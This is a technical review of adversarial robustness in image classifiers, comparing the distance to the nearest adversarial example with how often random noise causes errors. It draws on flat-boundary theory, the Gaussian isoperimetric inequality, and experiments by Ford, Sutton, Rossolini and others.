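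The 2016 theorem requires the radius of curvature R to be at least 5rd/m, multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 when m is large. With m at 1% of d, the radius must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, it must exceed 15,000 times that distance. The condition applies to the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary between two classes. Fawzi and colleagues considered this curvature too hard to estimate, so they drew two-dimensional slices instead. The boundaries in the slices looked almost straight except where a third class began.

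The requirement is sufficient but stricter than necessary for noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves x sideways in all d − 1 directions at once, so the average displacement of the boundary is about σ²(d − 1)/2 times the mean curvature. If the boundary bends sharply towards x in some directions and away from it in others, the effects largely cancel. But even a slight average bend matters when d is large. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 0.1, a mean curvature of 0.012 displaces the boundary by 0.18, which is the whole distance in the example.

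Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature directly for networks trained on CIFAR-10. At the boundary points they examined, the boundary always bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The curvature was notably smaller within random sets of directions than within sets of adversarial directions. This supports using the flat formula for noise, which mostly travels in random directions. In ordinarily trained networks, the mean curvature tended to be negative, meaning the boundary bends away from the image. Noise should then cross it even less often than it would cross a flat boundary at the same distance. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

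Paiton and colleagues also found evidence that adversarial perturbations are not isolated accidents. They searched for the nearest boundary point, then repeatedly for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, and random combinations of these directions usually reached it at similar distances. The search covered only 50 of 3,072 dimensions, so a network can have many adversarial directions and still withstand almost all noise.

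For real networks, Han and colleagues estimate the failure probability by replacing the network with a linear approximation at x. This avoids simple sampling, which they found needs about 10,000 noisy copies of each image on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The error of the linear estimate grows with the curvature and the scale of the noise.

### Noise and attacks in other norms

Fawzi and colleagues compared Euclidean lengths in both papers. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, asked how much larger the budget of uniform noise must be than the smallest attack when the same norm measures both. For the norm with exponent p, the ratio is proportional to

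d^(1/p) ‖w‖_q/‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The constant depends on the tolerated failure probability but not on the image. The factor ‖w‖_q comes from the dual-norm rule for attacks, and ‖w‖₂ comes from adding the variances of the noise.

| Norm of the ball | Factor | Only one non-zero weight | Equal magnitudes | Weights in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ | 1 | √d | 0.80√d |
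| Euclidean norm | √d | √d | √d | √d |
| L1 norm | d‖w‖∞/‖w‖₂ | d | √d | √(2d ln d) |

The first column of results shows how much the norm matters. If the classifier depends on only one pixel value, uniform noise in the maximum-norm cube changes that value about as much as an attack does. Noise in the L1 ball spreads a small total change over all d values, while the attacker applies the whole allowed change to the one value the classifier uses.

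Franceschi and colleagues extended the result to networks by replacing the limit on curvature with the simpler assumption that the part of the boundary within reach of the noise lies between two close parallel planes. This assumption allows small kinks, which the boundaries of many networks have because the networks consist of linear pieces. The researchers fitted one constant to a linear MNIST classifier and reused it for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images. With a tolerated failure rate of 1.5%, the formula predicted the measured noise levels well for every norm they tried.

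The formula also applies to image compression. Rounding pixel values to fewer levels produces errors that behave much like uniform noise in the maximum norm, so the formula predicts how coarsely an image can be stored before its label changes. On 8,000 ImageNet images the predictions were close, and most images kept their labels even at 3 bits, although the same network is easy to attack with imperceptible changes.

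### Predicting the nearest error from noise

So far the distance to the boundary has predicted the noise failures. Ford and colleagues turn the calculation round and use the noise failures to predict the distance. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each value moves a linear score by a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, so p = Φ(−r/σ). Solving for r gives

r = −σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and is negative when p is below one half. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away. The noise itself is far longer, about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 on a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. An error rate that many users would accept therefore implies an error 24 times closer than the typical noisy image on CIFAR-10, and 167 times closer on the photograph.

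Lowering the error rate moves the boundary away only slowly. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate a thousandfold, from 0.1% to one in a million, increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.31 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise of σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

At a Euclidean distance of 0.23, the size of the attack in the maximum norm depends on the weights. On a CIFAR-10 image it could be as small as 1.1/255, if the weights have equal magnitudes, or as large as 59/255, if only one pixel value matters.

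To see whether networks follow the formula, they found the noise level σ at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. They tested ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, and ordinary and noise-trained networks for ImageNet. Most results lay close to the line for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors further away than its error rate in noise implied.

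In a slice through a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.04, the attack found an error at a distance of 0.159, while the paper's prediction was 0.081. According to the caption, 0.21% of noisy copies were classified as "frog", but the formula gives 0.115 for that rate. The published prediction fits a rate of 2.1%, so either the rate or the prediction is probably a misprint. The error was further away than either prediction.

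The other slice goes through an ImageNet photograph of a panda, with σ = 0.08. The classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". For a flat boundary, that rate predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any class reached "indri" at 0.024. If the boundary were flat at that distance, about 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri". Either the boundary bends away from the panda, or noise causes far more errors than the "miniature poodle" rate suggests. Counting only one kind of noise error can therefore badly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

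### The case for a shared cause

Ford and colleagues call adversarial examples and errors in noise "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". The distances and the training results both support this. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and noise training each increased both the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the networks tolerated. Later attacks broke several ImageNet defences that only hid their gradients, and these defences did not improve robustness to Gaussian noise either.

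MNIST is the clearest exception. The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues resists small maximum-norm attacks, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random pixels turn black or white, its accuracy is 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The network appears to first convert each pixel to black or white at a threshold, which removes small changes but lets large ones flip a pixel completely. Because such a network is far from linear, its behaviour in strong noise can't be used to reliably estimate its distance to the nearest error.

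Despite the shared cause, a classifier can be attackable and still withstand noise, because the two results can come from different scales of noise. In the example with 3,072 values, uniform noise at 8/255 practically never causes an error. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.078, or about 20/255, causes an error 1% of the time at the same boundary, and the formula then recovers the correct distance of 0.18. A noise test can thus give evidence about attacks if the noise is strong enough to cause countable errors and the boundary is close to flat. A test that produces no errors supports only an estimate of the minimum distance, which also depends on flatness.

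*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same geometry to the variation between images, modeling the errors around an image as a cap on a sphere. It finds that most images lie well inside their region, but a small group lie so close to the boundary that random perturbations change their labels.

### What the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality proves

The flat-boundary formula also appears in a theorem that makes no assumption about the classifier. Take Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around a clean image x, and let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a noisy image lands in E with probability p, where p is below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, for any t ≥ 0, a noisy image lies within Euclidean distance t of E with probability at least

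Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t/σ).

At t = −σΦ⁻¹(p) this equals Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of the noisy images are within that distance of an error. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half are within 0.23 of an error and at least 99% are within 0.47, whatever the shape of E. These distances are exact when E is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so among classifiers with the same error rate in noise, a flat boundary keeps the median noisy image as far from errors as possible.

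The theorem applies to typical noisy images and does not bound the distance from the clean image x to its nearest error. Suppose a classifier for images with 3,072 values is wrong exactly when the perturbation is longer than 5.71. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noise samples are that long, and the median noisy image is only about 0.16 from an error. But the clean image is 5.71 from an error, nearly 25 times as far as the flat formula predicts. The clean image can also be much closer to an error than the formula predicts, if a tiny region of errors lies beside it and noise almost never lands there.

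Ford and colleagues stated this distinction and measured both distances. For the noisy images, they made 1,000 copies of each test image with added noise and ran a 200-step attack on every copy. The median distances were close to the theoretical maximum for all five networks. The true distances may be somewhat shorter, since an attack can miss the nearest error. For clean images, the evidence is the comparison with a flat boundary, which is an observation about particular networks, not a theorem. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a guarantee for the clean image is possible if the classifier instead takes a vote over noisy copies.

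The theorem does establish a necessary condition for robustness on noisy images. However it is trained, a classifier can keep the median noisy image more than 0.5 from any error at σ = 0.1 only if its error rate in that noise is below Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million.

A similar argument can apply to the test images themselves if their distribution is simple enough. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses artificial data spread evenly over high-dimensional spheres and proves an upper limit on the average distance from a test point to the nearest error. The limit depends on the test error, not on the model. Three trained networks came close to this limit, so their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed. But photographs don't cover a sphere evenly, and nobody knows their distribution well enough to repeat the proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory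 of deep learning, describes the result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

These arguments also assume that the classifier already makes some errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that a classifier with no ordinary test errors can still have adversarial examples when the classes lie close together. For example, the classifier that adds up the pixels labels all the pictures of lines correctly, but a change of Euclidean length 0.1, spread evenly over the whole picture, is enough to reverse its answer.

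## Two thousand random perturbations against one attack

The flat-boundary formulas describe an idealised classifier. Sutton and colleagues tested trained networks by applying 2,000 random perturbations to every attackable image, some of them ten times as long as the attack. Most images kept their labels. The noise still caused far more errors than a flat boundary would allow, probably because the attack often failed to find the nearest error.

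### One gradient and 2,000 draws

Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into its 45 pairs of classes and trained a small network on each pair, so that one network tells cats from aeroplanes and another tells dogs from trucks. They did the same with pairs from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, and from six classes of German traffic sign. They then tested each correctly labelled image in two steps:

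1. They computed the gradient of the loss at the image and moved the image along it, trying 256 evenly spaced Euclidean lengths from 0 to 5. They recorded the shortest length that changed the answer.
2. They drew 2,000 perturbations uniformly from a Euclidean ball with a radius of 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that length, and checked whether any of them changed the answer.

If no length up to 5 changed the answer, they counted the image as not attackable and skipped the second step. The limit of 5 is ten times RobustBench's Euclidean budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The average length of a successful attack on test images ranged from 0.35 (cats and dogs) to 1.47 (automobiles and horses).

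The attack is a Euclidean version of the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient only once, and if the boundary is curved, that gradient may not point toward the nearest part of it. The recorded length is therefore only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. A random perturbation drawn from the largest ball is therefore nearly always about ten times as long as the attack.

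### How often noise changed the answer

The table gives results for test images. The first three rows are medians over pairs of consecutively numbered classes (nine pairs each for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, five for the traffic signs). The ImageNet rows are for two ready-made networks that distinguish all 1,000 classes, tested on 20,480 images.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Attackable | Noise at 2 times the attack | 5 times | 10 times |
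|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.40% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.10% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

The noise columns give the share of attackable images on which at least one of the 2,000 draws changed the answer. This share is much larger than the average failure probability, because even an image with a 0.1% chance of failure per draw has an 86% chance of failing at least once in 2,000 draws.

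Sutton's lecture slides *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (2024) report tests on two CIFAR-10 images with random noise ten times as long as the attack. The noise changed the answer in 83 of 2,000 trials for a cat (about 4%) and 4 of 2,000 for an aeroplane (about 0.2%). Both images count fully towards the last column despite these low failure probabilities.

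When the random perturbations were twice as long as the attack's, 99.8% of the CIFAR-10 images that the attack could break survived all 2,000 draws. By the 3/n rule, each surviving image has at most a 0.15% probability of failing under random noise of this size, with 95% confidence.

The CIFAR-10 median of 40.57% comes from nine pairs, of which four are below 17% and five are above 40%. Over all 45 pairs, the median is 29%, and the values range from 4.7% for deer and horses to 58.8% for dogs and trucks. The share of attackable images varies less, from 70% to almost 100%. Its average is 89.8% in the paper's table but 79.5% in the text.

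The largest perturbations are easy to notice. The noise added to the cat image has a Euclidean length of 19.4, which is a typical change of 0.35 to every colour value. Sutton and colleagues did not clip the noisy images before classifying them, so many values fell outside the range from black to white. The networks' outputs on such images are weak evidence of how they would classify real photographs from a noisy camera.

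### Training with noise

Sutton and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images for the nine neighbouring pairs of CIFAR-10, with fresh noise each time a network saw an image. The table gives medians over the nine pairs, on test images without noise.

| Largest training noise per value | Clean accuracy | Attackable | Average attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.83 |
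| 0.1 | 94.75% | 95.30% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 88.80% | 97.98% | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 84.00% | 97.13% | 1.05 |

Noise from Euclidean balls of matching size gave similar results. Sutton and colleagues conclude that training with noise gives little protection against attacks and greatly reduces accuracy. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the longer attacks at the heaviest noise. The less accurate networks probably mislabel the images closest to the boundary even without a perturbation, and those images are then left out of the average.

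Training with the lightest noise shortened the average attack on all nine pairs, whereas Ford and colleagues found that noise training moved the nearest error further away. The difference may come from the attacks, since Ford and colleagues used many gradient steps and Sutton and colleagues used one gradient. If noise training makes a network smoother, a single gradient will point more directly at the boundary, and the recorded length can fall even though the boundary has not moved closer. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about how noise training affects the true distance to the boundary.

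### A bound for one image

Sutton and colleagues explain the rarity of noise errors with a theorem about a flat boundary. Let e be the Euclidean distance from the image to the boundary, r the radius of the noise ball and n the number of values in the image. The perturbations that cross the boundary form a cap of the ball, and this cap fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius √(r² − e²). Volume grows with the n-th power of the radius, so a random draw crosses the boundary with probability at most

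½(1 − e²/r²)^(n/2).

For a fixed ratio of r to e, the bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. When the noise ball's radius is twice the distance to the boundary, the bound is 12% in 10 dimensions and about 3 in 10 million in 100 dimensions. The number of random draws needed to find an error would then grow exponentially with the size of the image. Sutton and colleagues cite this as an objection to methods that certify robustness with noise.

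The linear calculation in the previous section, which uses the normal distribution, gives nearly the same answer. This theorem adds a bound that holds without approximation for noise from a Euclidean ball.

### Two overlapping balls

The bound applies to one image at a known distance from the boundary. To find out how common such images are, Sutton and colleagues model two classes as balls of radius 1 whose centres are 2e apart. The classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between the centres.

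When e is small, the balls overlap almost completely, and in two or three dimensions the classifier would do little better than guessing. In high dimensions it is accurate, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre. A typical point is therefore about e from the boundary, on the correct side. This holds even if the points are distributed unevenly within the balls, as long as their density never exceeds a fixed multiple of the uniform density.

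With evenly filled balls, e = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the theorems guarantee the following:

- The classifier mislabels at most 2 points in a million.
- An attack of length 0.1 can make it wrong on all but 2 points in a million.
- Noise from a ball of radius 0.1 makes it wrong with probability at most 3 in 100,000.

So one simple classifier can be accurate, open to attack at almost every point, and stable under random noise of the same size as the attack. The attack is easy to find because the gradient points straight at the boundary. A perturbation that moves one point well across the boundary will also work on nearly every other point of the same class.

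### What happens without a margin

In the second model, the gap between the classes can be removed. The model is a ball of radius 1 cut in half, with the halves separated so that their flat faces are 2e apart. Each half is one class, and the boundary lies midway between the faces, so every point is at least a distance e, the margin, from the boundary.

With a margin of e, noise from an n-dimensional ball of radius r causes an error with probability at most ¼(1 − e²/r²)^(n/2). For n = 3,072, r = 0.1 and e = 0.01, the bound is about 5 in 100 million.

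When the halves touch, the margin is zero. Sutton and colleagues prove that the probability of a noise error then stays above a positive constant however large n becomes. For large n it approaches arctan(r)/π, which is 3% for r = 0.1 and 25% for r = 1. A few hundred draws, each on a different random point, would almost certainly produce at least one error.

Noise of fixed length r typically moves a point towards the boundary by r/√n. Without a margin, the typical distance to the boundary also shrinks as 1/√n, so the noise keeps pushing some points across it. A margin keeps every point at least e from the boundary, while the distance the noise typically moves it continues to shrink as n grows.

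Sutton and colleagues correctly conclude that the margin hides a classifier's vulnerability from random tests, but this is no argument for removing the margin. Removing it makes the noise test work better only by making the classifier worse. Half of the points in the 3,072-dimensional model then lie within about 0.012 of the boundary, so attacks can be even shorter.

### Noise with a fixed maximum norm

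In both models, the Euclidean length of the noise stays fixed as n grows. Sutton and colleagues say their results need care when the maximum norm stays fixed instead, because the Euclidean length then grows in proportion to √n.

Suppose the typical change to each value is c, so that r = c√n. The bound for a flat boundary then no longer goes to zero. It settles at

½ exp(−e²/(2c²)),

the same value for images of any size, in line with the linear calculation for noise with a fixed budget. The theorems therefore don't show that noise within 8/255 of an image becomes exponentially less likely to cause errors as images get larger.

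### The theorem against the experiment

The theorem and the experiment agree that noise errors are rare at small sizes. The numbers themselves are far apart. For CIFAR-10 and noise ten times as long as the attack, the bound is

½ × 0.99¹⁵³⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

per draw. Over 2,000 draws, noise should change the answer on at most 0.02% of the attackable images, yet the median was 40.57%. The true probability for a flat boundary is about seven times smaller than the bound, which makes the mismatch worse.

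One measure of the mismatch is how large the ratio of the recorded attack's length to the true distance would have to be for a flat boundary to produce at least one error in 2,000 draws half of the time. The last column gives this ratio.

| Images | Noise length relative to the attack | Bound per draw | Images changed by noise | Ratio for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.17% | 8.2 |
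| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.57% | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 40.57% | 1.6 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 36.07% | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 10 | 10⁻³²⁹ | 2.5% | 11 |

Modestly overestimating the length of the shortest attack could account for much of the mismatch, even though the mismatch looks enormous as a probability. If the recorded attack on a CIFAR-10 image is 1.6 times as long as the shortest one, the image has an even chance of showing an error at the largest noise size. The CIFAR-10 figures would roughly fit a flat boundary if the recorded attack were more than 1.6 times the shortest length on about 40% of images, more than 3.3 times on a few per cent and more than 8 times on a handful.

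Sutton and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's rates may be low because its images are larger, with 150,528 values each. The theorem also predicts lower rates for larger images, but it does not allow a rate as high as 2.5%.

Fashion-MNIST is harder to compare because the paper lists 784 values per image, but the researchers copied each grey image into three colour channels, which gives 2,352. At ten times the attack's length, the bound is about 1% per draw for 784 values and 4 in a million for 2,352. With 784 values, 2,000 draws could change the answer on every image without conflicting with the bound. At five times the attack's length, the observed 13.35% is far too high to fit the bound for either number of values.

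### Did the attack miss the nearest error?

Some attacks were certainly longer than necessary. A random draw from a ball whose radius is the attack's length can't be longer than the attack, so any error it causes proves that a perturbation at least as short exists in another direction. If the boundary were flat and exactly at the recorded distance, such errors would have probability zero. They occurred on up to 0.26% of the attackable test images in a CIFAR-10 pair and on 1.84% in one pair of traffic signs. The tested lengths were about 0.02 apart, which probably explains some of these errors, because that spacing matters when an image lies almost on the boundary. The spacing is too fine to explain the results at ten times the attack's length on most CIFAR-10 pairs, where the average attack is 20 to 75 times as long as the spacing.

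The results for the cat and the aeroplane support the same conclusion. The formula that Ford and colleagues used, applied to the two images' failure rates, puts the boundary 0.61 from the cat and 0.20 from the aeroplane. The recorded attacks were 3.2 and 1.9 times as long, at 1.94 and 0.39. But these are only two images, chosen because noise did change the answer, and the formula assumes a flat boundary.

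Other researchers have found that one-step attacks are a poor way to measure distance. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations, scoring each against the shortest perturbation that any of them found for each image. An attack that always matched the shortest would score 100%. On CIFAR-10, the best Euclidean attacks scored 92.9%, while the one-step Euclidean attack scored 37.9%, even with a search for the smallest successful length. The scores are averages over five networks, four of them with defences, so the one-step attack may do better on the undefended networks that Sutton and colleagues trained. The scores compare areas under curves, so they are not ratios of perturbation lengths.

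### Or does the boundary curve?

A curved boundary could produce the same excess of noise errors even if every recorded distance were exact, which is why Fawzi and colleagues limited the curvature in their theorem for networks. Even a slight average bend is enough. For an image at a distance of 1 and noise of length 10, a mean curvature of 0.008 towards the image, equal to that of a sphere with a radius of 125, reduces the effective distance to 0.6. This gives an even chance of at least one error in 2,000 draws.

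Sutton and colleagues extend their theorems to uneven boundaries whose slope relative to a plane stays within some limit, but this doesn't remove the mismatch. Over a sideways distance of 10e, a boundary with a slope of one tenth can rise by e and reach the image's level, so the extended bound becomes useless at roughly that slope.

The CIFAR-10 pairs suggest that distance may matter. If the boundary were flat, the failure probability would depend only on the ratio r/e, so noise ten times as long as the attack should change the same share of images whether the attack is short or long. The median share was 11% among the 14 pairs whose average attack was shorter than 0.75, and 32% among the 21 pairs whose average attack was longer than 1. Curvature could explain this, since the boundary can bend more over a longer distance. But a single gradient also becomes a worse guide over longer distances,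 which could produce the same pattern.

The two explanations are connected, because a gradient can miss the nearest boundary point only if the network is nonlinear. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows slices of a network's decision boundary near an image. The boundary is sharply curved in some directions and flat in others, and it is far from the image in a slice along two random directions. A boundary like this could send a one-step attack in the wrong direction, yet affect the results of random noise almost as a flat boundary would.

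The better-supported explanation is that the attack missed the minimum. The errors at the attack's length prove that it did so on some images, and a modest miss would be enough to explain the rest. The best measurements are evidence against the curvature explanation, since Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks tend to bend away from the image. But they measured particular boundary points on other networks, so the boundary could still bend towards the image further out.

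If the attack often failed to find the shortest adversarial perturbation, the gap between attacks and noise is wider than the experiment suggests, because noise ten times as long as the recorded attack is more than ten times as long as the shortest one. This would strengthen the main finding of Sutton and colleagues, but their figures would overstate how often noise of a given relative length succeeds.

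Repeating the experiment with better attacks could separate the explanations. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, run several attacks and keep the shortest successful perturbation for each image, which gives the tightest upper bound those attacks can provide on the distance to the boundary. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a stricter check that starts from a strong attack and uses the verifier Reluplex to search for a provably smallest perturbation. Some of those searches ran out of time, so the check suits only a small number of cases. If noise ten times as long as the improved attack's perturbation almost never changed an answer on CIFAR-10, the original attack's failure to find the smallest perturbation would explain the mismatch. If the noise still changed the answer on a large share of images, the boundary would have to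 bend towards them.

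## Random noise biased towards an attack direction

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) uses noise biased towards an attack's direction to measure how far a perturbation can stray from the attack and still cause an error. This can't be measured from a successful attack alone, which gives one failing point, or from plain noise, which gives the share of the surrounding space that fails.

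### Up to 700,000 draws per image

Rossolini first tested undirected noise on ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. An image counted as failing if at least one of T random perturbations with a given maximum norm changed the network's answer. T ranged from 2 to 2,048, with a further test at 700,000. Even with 700,000 perturbations per image, noise caused errors on far fewer images than the attacks did, except when the maximum norm was large.

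An image classified correctly in all 700,000 draws has a failure probability below about 4 in a million, by the 3/n rule. If the decision boundary is flat, 2,048 draws have an even chance of finding an error when the boundary is 3.4 standard deviations of the noise away. Increasing the number of draws about 340 times, to 700,000, raises that distance by only about 40%, to 4.8 standard deviations.

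If noise shifts every value by +8/255 or −8/255 at random, the Euclidean distance it moves an image towards a flat boundary has a standard deviation of 0.031. The largest such move in 700,000 draws is about 0.15. With shifts of the same size, the sign attack can reach a flat boundary up to 12.2 away on an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values.

### Shifting the noise

To bias the noise, Rossolini takes an image x with d values and a perturbation δ from some attack, and proceeds as follows:

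1. Divide δ by its Euclidean length, which gives a direction v of length 1.
2. Draw a random number from the standard normal distribution for each of the d values, and add κv to the result. The number κ sets the strength of the bias.
3. Rescale the sum so that it has the same size as δ, in the norm that limited the attack.
4. Add it to x and check the answer.

Rossolini repeats steps 2 to 4 with 256 draws per image and records the share that cause errors, called the "directional perturbation risk". When κ = 0, the noise is not biased towards any direction. As κ grows, the draws concentrate around v, and in the limit every draw is the attack.

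The random part has a Euclidean length of about √d, or 388 on ImageNet, so it outweighs the bias as long as κ is well below that. Rossolini's reference value is lower still, the fourth root of d, which is about 19 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. The cosine of the angle between the noise and the attack is typically

κ/√(d + κ²),

or about 0.05 at the reference value on ImageNet. The noise is then 87 degrees away from the attack, and the attack's direction accounts for only about 0.3% of its squared length.

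### Strong attacks and narrow directions

The table gives results for an undefended ResNet-50 on 2,000 random ImageNet photographs. The noise columns show the average failure rate at the reference κ.

| Attack | Success at 8/255 | Biased noise at 8/255 | κ for a 25% failure rate at 8/255 | Biased noise, Euclidean budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 | 6.9% |
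| Projected gradient descent, 5 steps | 100% | 3.6% | 135 | 5.4% |
| PGN | 100% | 8.0% | 52 | 16.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 11.8% | 37 | 19.7% |
| Single gradient step | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 | 20.0% |
| DN | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 | 26.6% |

MI-FGSM takes ten sign steps with momentum, so each step partly continues the previous ones. PGN also adds noise at every step and favours regions where the loss is flat. DN, Rossolini's own attack, also takes ten steps, and at each one it averages the gradient over ten noisy copies of the image, with the noise biased towards the current perturbation.

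Twenty-step projected gradient descent fools the network on every image, but noise biased towards its direction causes the fewest errors. The single sign step fails to fool the network on nearly a tenth of the images, yet noise biased towards its direction causes errors more than four times as often. Rossolini concludes that the success rate alone can mislead people who use attacks to judge safety under random disturbances, and that a weak attack may be more useful to them.

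A likely reason is that the longer search adapts to bends in the boundary along its path. The single step uses the gradient at the original image, which may better describe the region around that image on average.

DN's lead over the single step is less impressive because DN uses 100 gradients instead of one and optimises the quantity that the table reports. On the vision transformer ViT-B, DN and the single step have nearly equal failure rates at 8/255 (8.2% and 8.1%), although DN fools the model on many more images. Twenty-step projected gradient descent again comes last, with 1.9%.

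### Confidence under biased noise

Rossolini also compared each image's failure rate with the network's confidence on the unperturbed image, using DN at 8/255. At κ = 5, the images that failed on nearly every draw mostly had low confidence, and confident predictions almost never failed. At κ = 20, some images with higher confidence failed too, more often on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B. By κ = 50, many confident predictions failed.

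(For ViT-B, the appendix states that no image with confidence above 0.8 had a failure rate below one half at κ = 20. This contradicts the rest of the analysis, and "below" is probably a slip for "above".)

Raina and Gales found confidence a very poor guide to which images withstand attacks on every model. The two findings are compatible because weakly biased noise moves an image only a short way towards the boundary, so it mainly affects images that were already close, where two classes often have similar scores. Low confidence may therefore help identify images at risk from noise, even though high confidence does not protect an image from an attacker.

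### How random is noise with κ = 19?

Random noise in 150,528 dimensions is extremely unlikely to produce the 87-degree angle at the reference κ, even though the angle looks ordinary. Rossolini nonetheless describes failures at this κ as statistically plausible under uniform noise.

Before rescaling, the component of undirected noise along v has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Biasing the noise moves that mean to κ. At the reference value, the component of a typical biased draw along v is nearly 20 standard deviations above the undirected mean, and the probability that an undirected draw aligns with the attack that well is below 10⁻⁸⁰. Anyone who knew v could therefore tell the two kinds of noise apart from a single draw. Even at κ = 2, a guess based on one draw would be right 84% of the time.

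In the earlier example of a flat boundary with 3,072 equal weights, undirected noise as long as the full sign attack crosses the boundary with probability 4 × 10⁻⁹. Biased noise of the same length, at the reference value of 7.4, crosses it about 95% of the time. A classifier can therefore fail often at the reference value and still be almost perfectly stable under ordinary noise.

Rossolini supports the choice of reference value for κ with rank correlations between the images' failure rates under biased and undirected noise. The correlation stays high as κ rises from zero and then falls rapidly, with the reference value near the start of the fall. This is evidence that largely the same images are at risk under both kinds of noise, but not that their failure rates are similar, since two measures can rank images identically while one is a billion times the other.

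The reference value is therefore a convention. Rossolini's appendix describes it as "not intended to be an optimal or universal choice" and bases the conclusions on the pattern across low values of κ. That pattern supports the ranking of the attacks, but it doesn't show that a noisy camera would face a 3.1% or 17.8% risk.

### Equal maximum norm, unequal length

The results at 8/255 have a second problem. Rescaling Gaussian noise to a given Euclidean length produces exactly uniform directions when κ is zero. Rossolini acknowledges that rescaling is only approximate in other norms, but argues that it divides the noise by a nearly constant factor and keeps its directions diverse. In the maximum norm, that factor makes the noise much shorter than the attack in Euclidean length.

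The largest of many normal draws is far bigger than a typical one. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) estimated the largest of 150,528 draws at about 4.36 standard deviations, which they needed to set the step size of an attack. The largest draw in absolute value, which may be negative, is about 4.5 standard deviations. If the largest change is 8/255, the typical change is therefore about 1.8/255.

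| Perturbation of an ImageNet photograph at 8/255 | Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| Sign attack, or random signs | 12.2 |
| Uniform noise in the cube | 7.0 |
| Gaussian noise rescaled to the maximum norm | 2.7 |

So the noise at 8/255 is less than a quarter as long as the sign attack. In the example with 3,072 values, this rescaling cuts the failure rate at the reference κ from about 95% to practically zero. The 3.1% for projected gradient descent is valid for this noise, but noise as long as the attack could well make the classifier fail more often.

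The Euclidean tests don't have this problem because the noise and the attack have the same length. DN also ranks first in these tests and the two versions of projected gradient descent rank last, so the main finding about the attacks still holds. If Rossolini rescaled the 700,000 undirected draws in the same way, their reach at a flat boundary falls from 0.15 to about 0.03. Neither figure is close to the attack's reach, so longer noise wouldn't have closed that gap.

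### A narrow region or a distant one

A low failure rate could mean that the attack found a narrow, localised region of errors, as Rossolini interprets it, but it could equally mean that a broad region begins some way from the image. If the boundary is flat, for example, errors fill half of the space, but biased noise doesn't reach them unless it moves the image far enough along the attack direction. With a Euclidean budget of 2 and the reference κ, the noise moves the image about 0.10 in that direction, one twentieth of the attack's length.

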